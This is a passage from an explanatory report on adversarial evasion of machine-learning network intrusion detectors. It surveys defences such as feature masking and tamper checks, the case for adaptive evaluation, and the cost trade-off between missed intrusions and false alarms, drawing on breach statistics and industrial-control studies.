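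A feature with any rating of zero scores 0, as a destination address does. If the mean size of outgoing packets is strongly correlated with three other features, its ratings are 1, 1, 0.5625, 1 and 0.5, and its score is 0.78. Features that score 0.87 or above count as easy to change, so this one falls in the middle class.

The defence can drop the risky features and retrain the detector, or mask them by replacing their values with a typical one from the training data. Masking can apply during both training and use, or only during use. In the test on altered UNSW-NB15 records, masking the easy features during use was enough to reduce the attack success rate to 0%, even with the middle class left unmasked.

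UNSW-NB15 has only four features in the middle class. An attacker who knew about the mask would concentrate on those four, but the altered records came from standard methods with their published settings. The low success rate is therefore better evidence about the masked features than about the remaining ones.

They also repeated their level 4 test, the blind padding of real packets, against the defended detectors. Padding no longer evaded the support vector machine or the convolutional network at all. It had not evaded the plain neural network or the random forest even without a defence, so the test shows no benefit for those two.

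The list of features is also questionable. Reply features score low, but an intruder who runs the attack differently, as in the experiments by Verkerken and colleagues, might change the replies as well as the outgoing packets. Neither padding nor editing finished records tests for this.

In 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy reduced the number of features without considering which ones an attacker controls. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. Attack success rates generally rose as the number of features grew from 30 to 123, as expected if many small changes add up. They also rose with the number of layers, and networks that used ReLU were harder to evade than those that used two smoother activation functions. A small network with few features was harder to evade than deeper, adversarially trained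 ones.

However, all three of their methods follow gradients, and another kind of search may still evade a network that resists them, as happened with Zaro's detectors.

### Flagging altered inputs

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and checks records separately for signs of tampering. *MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, combines two checks. The first compares the detector's label with that of a model that labels each record according to the known records near it. A record is suspicious if the detector labels it benign but its neighbours are mostly malicious. The second adds small random noise to the record several times and looks for changes in the detector's label. Attacks that keep changes small tend to leave a record close to the decision boundary, where noise often changes the label.

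The abstract reports that MANDA caught 98.41% of altered inputs at a 5% false-positive rate. In the detailed results on NSL-KDD, the neighbour check alone achieved that figure, against a stepwise version of FGSM. The full system caught 92.88% of inputs altered by FGSM, 98.04% of those altered by the stepwise version and 95.93% of those altered by Carlini and Wagner's method.

These figures are shares of the altered records that had already fooled the detector, not attack success rates. With changes of up to 5% of a feature's range, Carlini and Wagner's method reduced the detector's accuracy from 90.64% to 42.68%, a success rate of about 53%. If the second check catches 95.93% of those successes, about 2% of attempts get past both. The attempts include benign records altered to cause false alarms.

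*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses six classifiers and three signals: how uncertain the classifiers are, how much they disagree, and how far the record lies from typical benign traffic. Each signal alone performed poorly, with an AUC between 0.138 and 0.549. An AUC of 0.138 means altered records usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. A weighted combination reached 0.971, but the weights came from records altered by known methods, so this defence also depends on which alterations it was prepared for.

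### Attacks designed against the defence

Carlini and Wagner developed their method to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing methods from 95% to 0.5%. It made the gradient of the final probability almost vanish, so methods that followed that gradient failed. Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead and succeeded on every image they tried. The earlier methods had stopped working, but the network was still about as easy to fool as before.

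Experience of this kind led robustness researchers to ask for adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. This has several practical consequences:

- The attack has to target the complete system, including any second check, and not a stand-in or the detector as it was before the defence.
- If the defence blocks one way of searching, the evaluator has to try another, such as a different loss or a search without gradients.
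- The search has to be strong enough to pass simple checks. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, and success should approach 100% when the budget becomes very large.

*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) studies a related problem with the roles reversed. An observer uses a classifier to identify devices from their traffic, and the defender disguises that traffic. The weakest observer has trained only on undisguised traffic. The main test trains a new observer from scratch on traffic disguised by the same defence it will face. Most tests of intrusion detectors resemble the test with the weakest observer, because the attack was prepared without taking the defence into account.

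The studies above compare as follows:

| Study and defence | Result | How far the attack took the defence into account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, training on altered records | 59.70% success to 3.89% | Standard methods, also used in training |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, masking | 59.70% success to 0% | Standard methods and settings |
| Alatawi, trained group of models | 0.56 success to 0.03 | Not at all, since a stand-in network produced the records |
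| Nasir and colleagues, extended training | 91.1% PGD success to 66.8% | Access to the network's weights, but a short PGD search |
| Wang and colleagues, two checks | 93% to 98% of altered inputs caught | A separate test aimed at one of the two checks |
| Olukola and Rahimi, six models and three signals | 4.2% success | Two attacks with full knowledge of the design |

For adversarial training, a strong attack that uses the retrained network's own weights is close to an adaptive attack, because the defence adds no separate component to evade. Nasir and colleagues come close to this standard, and their results are also the least favourable to the defence.

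Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and pushes each record well past the decision boundary, so that random noise no longer flips the model's answer. As the attacker pushed records further, the noise check's AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.895, but the combined system's AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.980 because the neighbour check still worked.

But the attack was not designed to fool the neighbour check. A more thorough attacker would search for a change that makes the detector label the record benign and also gives it benign neighbours. Wang and colleagues argue that such a record would no longer describe an intrusion, since altered intrusions must stay close to the original ones. That assumption is doubtful, because in Verkerken and colleagues' password-guessing experiments, two versions of one tool formed separate clusters even though both guessed passwords.

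Olukola and Rahimi go furthest of the 2026 studies, testing their system against two attacks that assume full knowledge of it. The system kept 94.4% accuracy, and the attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time. Olukola and Rahimi state that withstanding two attacks does not guarantee robustness. The attacks may also have been weak, because the system's accuracy over the whole evaluation, including clean records, was only 84.8%. An attacker with full knowledge can also use the ordinary methods, so the strongest informed attack should do at least as much damage as they do. The comparison is rough because the wider evaluation included methods that reshape traffic more drastically.

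None of these studies clearly meets the standard. A low success rate against an uninformed attacker still has some value, since real intruders rarely know much about the detector they face. But such a test should also have the attacker use realistic means, such as changes to traffic. In Alatawi's test, the attacker does not know the defence but edits finished records directly, so the test matches neither the worst case nor a likely intruder.

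### The cost in unaltered detection

A defence can lower an attack's success rate and still make the detector worse at catching unaltered malicious flows. In the earlier invented example, a detector catches 90% of unaltered malicious flows and 36% of altered ones, so the attack's success rate is 60%. Suppose a defended version catches 70% of unaltered flows and 49% of altered ones. The attack's success rate falls to 1 − 0.49 / 0.70 = 30%, but the detector misses three times as many unaltered malicious flows.

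Which version catches more depends on q, the share of malicious flows that intruders alter. The defence gains 13 points on altered flows and loses 20 on the rest, so it comes out ahead only if

q × 13 > (1 − q) × 20

which requires q to be above about 61%. Nobody has a good estimate of q for real networks, and the evidence on what real attackers do gives no reason to think it is that high.

Removing features did not always reduce detection. When elShehaby and Matrawy kept only the features in the hardest-to-change class and retrained their neural network, its detection rate on UNSW-NB15 rose from 99.91% to 99.98%. Masking features only during use was less reliable. On the captures of real malware traffic, it cut the support vector machine's detection rate for unaltered intrusions from 99.7% to 30.6%. The attack success rate against the masked model was 0%, but the undefended model would have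 caught roughly 77% of TCP flows and 60% of UDP flows even if an intruder had padded every one. Adjusting the masked model's threshold and class weights afterwards raised its F1 score for malicious traffic from 0.44 to 0.82.

The smaller feature sets in their 2026 study also reduced detection. The smallest network missed about one unaltered intrusion in 5,000 with all 123 features, about one in 1,100 with 30, and about one in 19 with 12. The paper calls the loss at 12 features an acceptable trade-off, but with 30 features the loss was much smaller and the attack success rate was often lower than with 12.

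False alarms can hide the cost completely. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined seven classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct benign records and treats poorly reconstructed ones as malicious. The autoencoder gives a second opinion on everything the classifiers call benign. They also trained the classifiers on records altered by FGSM and by a generator network, the same two methods used in the tests. Their detection rates, which the conclusion gives for unaltered traffic, were:

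| Version | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers only | 72.42% | 86.05% |
| With autoencoder | 77.80% | 86.23% |
| With altered training records | 90.29% | 99.78% |
| With both | 92.99% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training seems to have improved ordinary detection too, but the full system built by Soltani and colleagues has a reported recall of only 73.95% on unaltered UNSW-NB15 records, below the 81.88% of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. That recall is consistent with the system's 99.97% detection rate for malicious records if it is an average over the malicious and benign classes. The system must then have classified only about 48% of benign records correctly. The published precision and F1 score match the same split. This implies that the system caught nearly every intrusion but raised false alerts for about 52% of benign records.

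## What missed intrusions cost

Whether a detector like the one Soltani and colleagues built is better than one that misses more intrusions but raises fewer false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often intrusions happen.

### The expected cost of a detector

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, put both errors on one scale. If the operator acts on every alert and on nothing else, the average cost per connection is

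expected cost = (1 − p) × α + C × p × β

p is the base rate (the share of connections that are malicious), α is the false-positive rate and β is the miss rate. C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, so the result is a multiple of the cost of one false alarm.

They apply the formula to one day of the 1998 DARPA evaluation, the source of the traffic in NSL-KDD. That day had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, a base rate of about 0.0065%. For a detector with a 72% detection rate and a 0.015% false-positive rate, and an assumed C of 500, the cost per session is

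0.99993 × 0.00015 + 500 × 0.0000652 × 0.28 ≈ 0.0093

Misses account for about 98% of this, although the detector produces more than twice as many false alarms as true ones.

Sometimes the lowest-cost policy is to ignore the detector. With C still at 500, ignoring every alert is best if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are malicious, and treating every session as an intrusion is best if more than about 0.7% are. In between, the best threshold falls as the base rate rises. Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the detection curve (AUC) as a way to choose a detector because it doesn't account for costs or the base rate.

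C is hard to estimate because the cost of a miss includes all the damage an intruder does before someone notices, and companies rarely share such figures.

### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the best-known treatment of base rates in this field. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

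The same reasoning gives the share of alerts that point to real intrusions. With D as the detection rate,

share of alerts that are real = (p × D) / (p × D + (1 − p) × α)

Axelsson imagined a small organisation whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. These are the results for three detectors:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are real |
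| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

A 30-point drop in the detection rate barely changes how far an operator can trust an alert, but a hundredfold rise in false positives makes alerts nearly worthless. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate below about 1 in 100,000. Zaro's thresholds, like those in many benchmark tests, allow 1 in 100, about a thousand times that limit.

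How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

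### Misses when intruders alter some flows

Evasion adds to the misses and leaves the false alarms alone. Let q again be the share of malicious flows that intruders alter, and let S be the attack success rate among flows that the detector would otherwise have caught. The detector still catches a share D of the unaltered flows. Among the altered ones it catches D × (1 − S), provided that flows it missed before alteration stay missed. Adding the two groups gives

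detection rate = (1 − q) × D + q × D × (1 − S) = D × (1 − q × S)

miss rate = 1 − D × (1 − q × S)

In this example, a network carries a million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The table uses S = 60% and keeps C at 500.

| Per day | No flows altered | A tenth of malicious flows altered | All malicious flows altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
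| Malicious flows missed | 1 | 7 | 60 |
| Malicious flows caught | 99 | 93 | 40 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.98% | 0.92% | 0.39% |
| Expected cost, in false alarms | 10,500 | 13,500 | 40,200 |

An operator would struggle to notice even the worst case. Total alerts would fall by only 60, from about 10,100 to 10,040, while the number of false alerts would vary by about 100 from day to day by chance. About 60 in 990,000 of the flows that raise no alert would be malicious, so "no alert" would still be correct more than 99.99% of the time.

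Evasion can also make a worthwhile detector cost more than it saves. Without evasion, the detector raises 9,999 false alarms for 99 catches, so acting on its alerts saves money only if a miss costs more than about 101 times as much as a false alarm. When attackers alter every malicious flow, the break-even point rises to about 250 times. An organisation that put the cost of a miss at 200 false alarms would then save money by switching the detector off, though it probably wouldn't know this.

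The result is only as accurate as the values of q and S, which are both uncertain on real networks. New kinds of intrusion can do similar damage without being altered. Suppose ten of the 100 malicious flows came from unseen families, and the detector caught a quarter of those ten, as Zaro's neural detectors did on average. It would then miss about seven more flows a day, slightly more than the six added by altering a tenth of the traffic.

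### Why lowering the threshold is a costly remedy

A lower threshold would catch some of the altered flows, but it also applies to the 999,900 benign ones.

Suppose that lowering the detection threshold raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%, cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 30%, and raises detection of unaltered malicious flows to 99.5%. If intruders alter every malicious flow, the detector catches about 70 of them instead of 40, but false alerts rise from 9,999 to 99,990. That is about 3,000 more false alerts for each additional malicious flow caught, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if missing a malicious flow costs more than about 3,000 times as much as a false alert.

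The general condition follows from the cost formula. Lowering the threshold reduces the expected cost only if

(gain in detection rate) / (rise in false-positive rate) > (1 − p) / (C × p)

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and C = 500, the right side is about 20. So each added percentage point of false positives has to raise detection by about 20 points, but in the example it raises detection by only 3.3.

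If checking an alert takes one minute, 10,000 alerts occupy about 21 people for an eight-hour shift, and 100,000 occupy about 208. Staff would stop checking long before alerts reached that number, and the extra detections would go unread.

A lower threshold can make sense for a small part of the network. If a critical server receives 1,000 flows a day, a 10% false-positive rate gives about 100 false alerts, which one person could review. A missed intrusion also does more damage there, which is another reason to lower the threshold.

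### Missed flows and unnoticed intrusions

Miss rates are calculated per flow, but the harm to an organisation comes from intrusions, and one intrusion can produce many flows. Axelsson raised this as the "unit of analysis" problem, asking how much data a detector has to examine before anyone can say it missed an intrusion. Missing nine of an intrusion's ten flows may do little harm if the tenth triggers an alert in time.

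Suppose the 100 malicious flows belong to ten intrusions of ten flows each, and intruders alter all of them with a 60% success rate. The chance that an entire intrusion passes depends on whether its flows evade separately or together. Leaving aside the detector's 1% of ordinary misses:

| How the ten flows behave | Chance that all ten pass | Unnoticed intrusions per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each evades independently | 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% | 0.06 |
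| Three groups of near-copies, each group independent | 0.6³ ≈ 22% | 2.2 |
| All evade or fail together | 60% | 6 |

In every row, an average of six in ten flows pass the detector, so counting flows would give the same success rate for all three. But the number of unnoticed intrusions ranges from about one every 16 days to six a day.

For automated tools, the bottom row is probably closer to the truth, because their near-identical flows tend to evade detection or get caught together, as in the password-guessing experiments by Mohammadian and colleagues and by Verkerken and colleagues. But an intruder who scans the network, guesses a password and then copies files produces three quite different kinds of traffic, and a change that hides one may not hide the others. The middle row roughly represents this case.

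All of this assumes that someone reads the alerts. If staff can check only a tenth of them, chosen at random, then even with independent flows the chance that nobody notices the intrusion is

(1 − 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 67%

Without any evasion, it would still be about 35%. Here the many false alerts do more to hide the intruder than the first few percentage points of attack success. Staff don't choose alerts at random, and ten alerts about one machine are easier to spot than ten scattered ones, so the true figures should be lower.

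Ulvila and Gaffney count an intrusion as detected only if someone notices it before it does damage and responds immediately and effectively. By that standard, an intrusion is missed if the detector first alerts on the flow that carries the stolen files out.

Some intrusions need only one flow to do damage, such as a flow that sends a command to a factory machine. In these cases, independent and joint evasion are the same, and a 60% success rate means a 60% chance that the intrusion goes undetected.

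Intruders have also been leaving defenders less time to act on an early alert. In some intrusions, one group breaks in and passes the access to another, which may then deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It found that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a detector misses the break-in and catches the next step, the organisation may have almost no time to act.

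### Other layers of defence

Most organisations don't rely on a flow detector alone. They may also run software that monitors each computer, keep login records and restrict which machines can communicate. Ulvila and Gaffney show how two independent detectors combine if the operator responds to an alert from either:

miss rate = β₁ × β₂

false-positive rate = α₁ + α₂ − α₁ × α₂

For example, if evasion raises the flow detector's miss rate to 60% and software on the computers misses 30% of intrusions, the two together miss 18%. Even a weak second detector helps. In the DARPA example, the first detector caught 72% of intrusions. Adding a second that caught 50% and was worse in every other respect too raised the combined rate to 86% and nearly halved the expected cost.

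The multiplication assumes independence. Two classifiers that read the same flow record are probably not independent, as Alatawi's voting groups suggest. A program that monitors activity on the computer itself uses different evidence, so a change to packet timing would not affect it directly.

That second layer is often missing on routers and remote-access gateways, which usually can't run standard monitoring software. Mandiant (2026) found that some intruders stay on these devices, and attributes much of the recent rise in the time intruders spend undetected to such cases. Network traffic may be the only evidence available there, so a missed flow is closer to being a missed intrusion.

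Other measures limit the damage from an intrusion without detecting it. Backups that an ordinary administrator account can't delete make ransomware less harmful, and encryption makes stolen files less useful to a thief. These measures lower C instead of β, and they work no matter how good the evasion method is.

### What late detection costs

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours, the median intruder was inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Korean workers getting IT jobs at foreign companies. Intruders using one type of malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered an intruder who had stayed longer, they could no longer tell how the break-in had happened.

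In 52% of the cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself, compared with 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, the first sign came from outside, so the victim's own defences had either missed the intrusion or raised alerts that nobody acted on, and the figures don't show which. They also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true time to detection is probably longer.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. The study covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026*. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, gives the figures most relevant to late detection:

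| Group | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Breaches that lasted over 200 days | $5.65 million |
| Shorter breaches | $4.32 million |
| Healthcare | $6.64 million |
| Industrial organisations | $5.50 million |

Organisations took 247 days on average to find and contain a breach. Mandiant's figure of 14 days is a median and covers only the time until someone notices the intruder, so the two are not comparable.

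The long breaches cost $1.33 million more than the short ones, but the delay may not have caused the whole difference. A breach that reaches many systems takes longer to contain and would cost more anyway. Only 55% of the breaches were malicious, and the rest came from human error or system failures, which a flow detector isn't meant to catch. Hospitals had the highest average cost of any industry, but that figure leaves out the harm to patients whose treatment is delayed when systems fail.

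The IBM figures allow a rough check on the cost formula. Suppose the invented network, with its 36,500 malicious flows a year, suffers one serious breach a year, and early detection would save the full $1.33 million. That saving averages about $36 per malicious flow, because most malicious flows are scans and failed password guesses that lead to nothing. If a false alert costs $25 of staff time, C is about 1.5, far below 500. Checking every false alert at a 1% false-positive rate would cost about $91 million a year.

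At Axelsson's false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the false alerts would cost about $91,000 a year, and the detector could easily pay for itself. This probably explains why a detector with an excellent benchmark score at a 1% false-positive rate can be impractical on a busy network. It also means C should be based on the organisation's own losses per intrusion rather than the average cost of a widely reported breach.

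### Industrial control systems

The calculation changes where one command can damage equipment or stop a service. Ulvila and Gaffney write that the cost of a miss could include, for example, the shutdown of a power grid.

Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues tested detectors for industrial networks in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations* (April 2026). The Modbus TCP protocol lets operators' computers read measurements from industrial equipment and send it commands. It has no way to check who sent a command, so a network detector may be one of the few safeguards.

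The detectors were a decision tree, a random forest and a set of boosted trees, not neural networks. The researchers placed the intruder either on a device outside the industrial network, on an operator's station, or on a piece of field equipment. They changed the traffic itself in five ways and reran the exporter. The detection rate fell below 50% in 31 of the 45 combinations of detector, position and change.

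| Intruder's position | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Cases below 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside device | 99.9% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 8 of 15 |
| Operator's station | 78% to 84% | 18% to 82% | 9 of 15 |
| Field equipment | 91% to 95% | 0% to 62% | 14 of 15 |

In some cases the changes barely lowered detection. On the operator's station, one change lowered the random forest's detection rate only from 83.0% to 82.3%. The assumed attacker could not see the detector's outputs or its model. Galli and colleagues used saved captures from a testbed, so no real equipment received the altered commands, and the results can't show what would have happened to a physical process.

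The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common attacks are. The datasets had 20 benign flows for every malicious one. On the operator's station, 88% of the forest's alerts on unaltered traffic were real. Given its detection rate, that implies a false-positive rate of about 0.56%. If only one flow in 10,000 were malicious and both rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of its alerts would be real. Industrial traffic is very regular, so a detector built for one plant might do better.

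Intrusions into such systems are not rare. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a lecture by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and it believes that about 75% had links to states. The report does not give details of how intruders got in or how often a detector missed them, so it is evidence that missed intrusions in this sector are very harmful, but not that evasion is common.

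### AI-assisted attacks and basic security

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents to run hacking tools. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

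In the cost formula, this mainly raises the base rate. Suppose malicious flows in the invented network rose from 100 to 1,000 a day. With no evasion, the detector would miss 10 a day instead of 1, and if intruders altered a tenth of the flows, it would miss 69. About 9% of alerts would be real instead of 1%, but staff would have ten times as many intrusions to deal with.

The NCSC also described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, which suggests that their users are putting little effort into evasion, and it warned that future tools might prioritise stealth. A detector that works well against today's traffic could then quickly lose much of its value. Installing security updates and removing forgotten access keys would remain useful, because an intruder who evades the detector still can't exploit a weakness that the organisation has already fixed.
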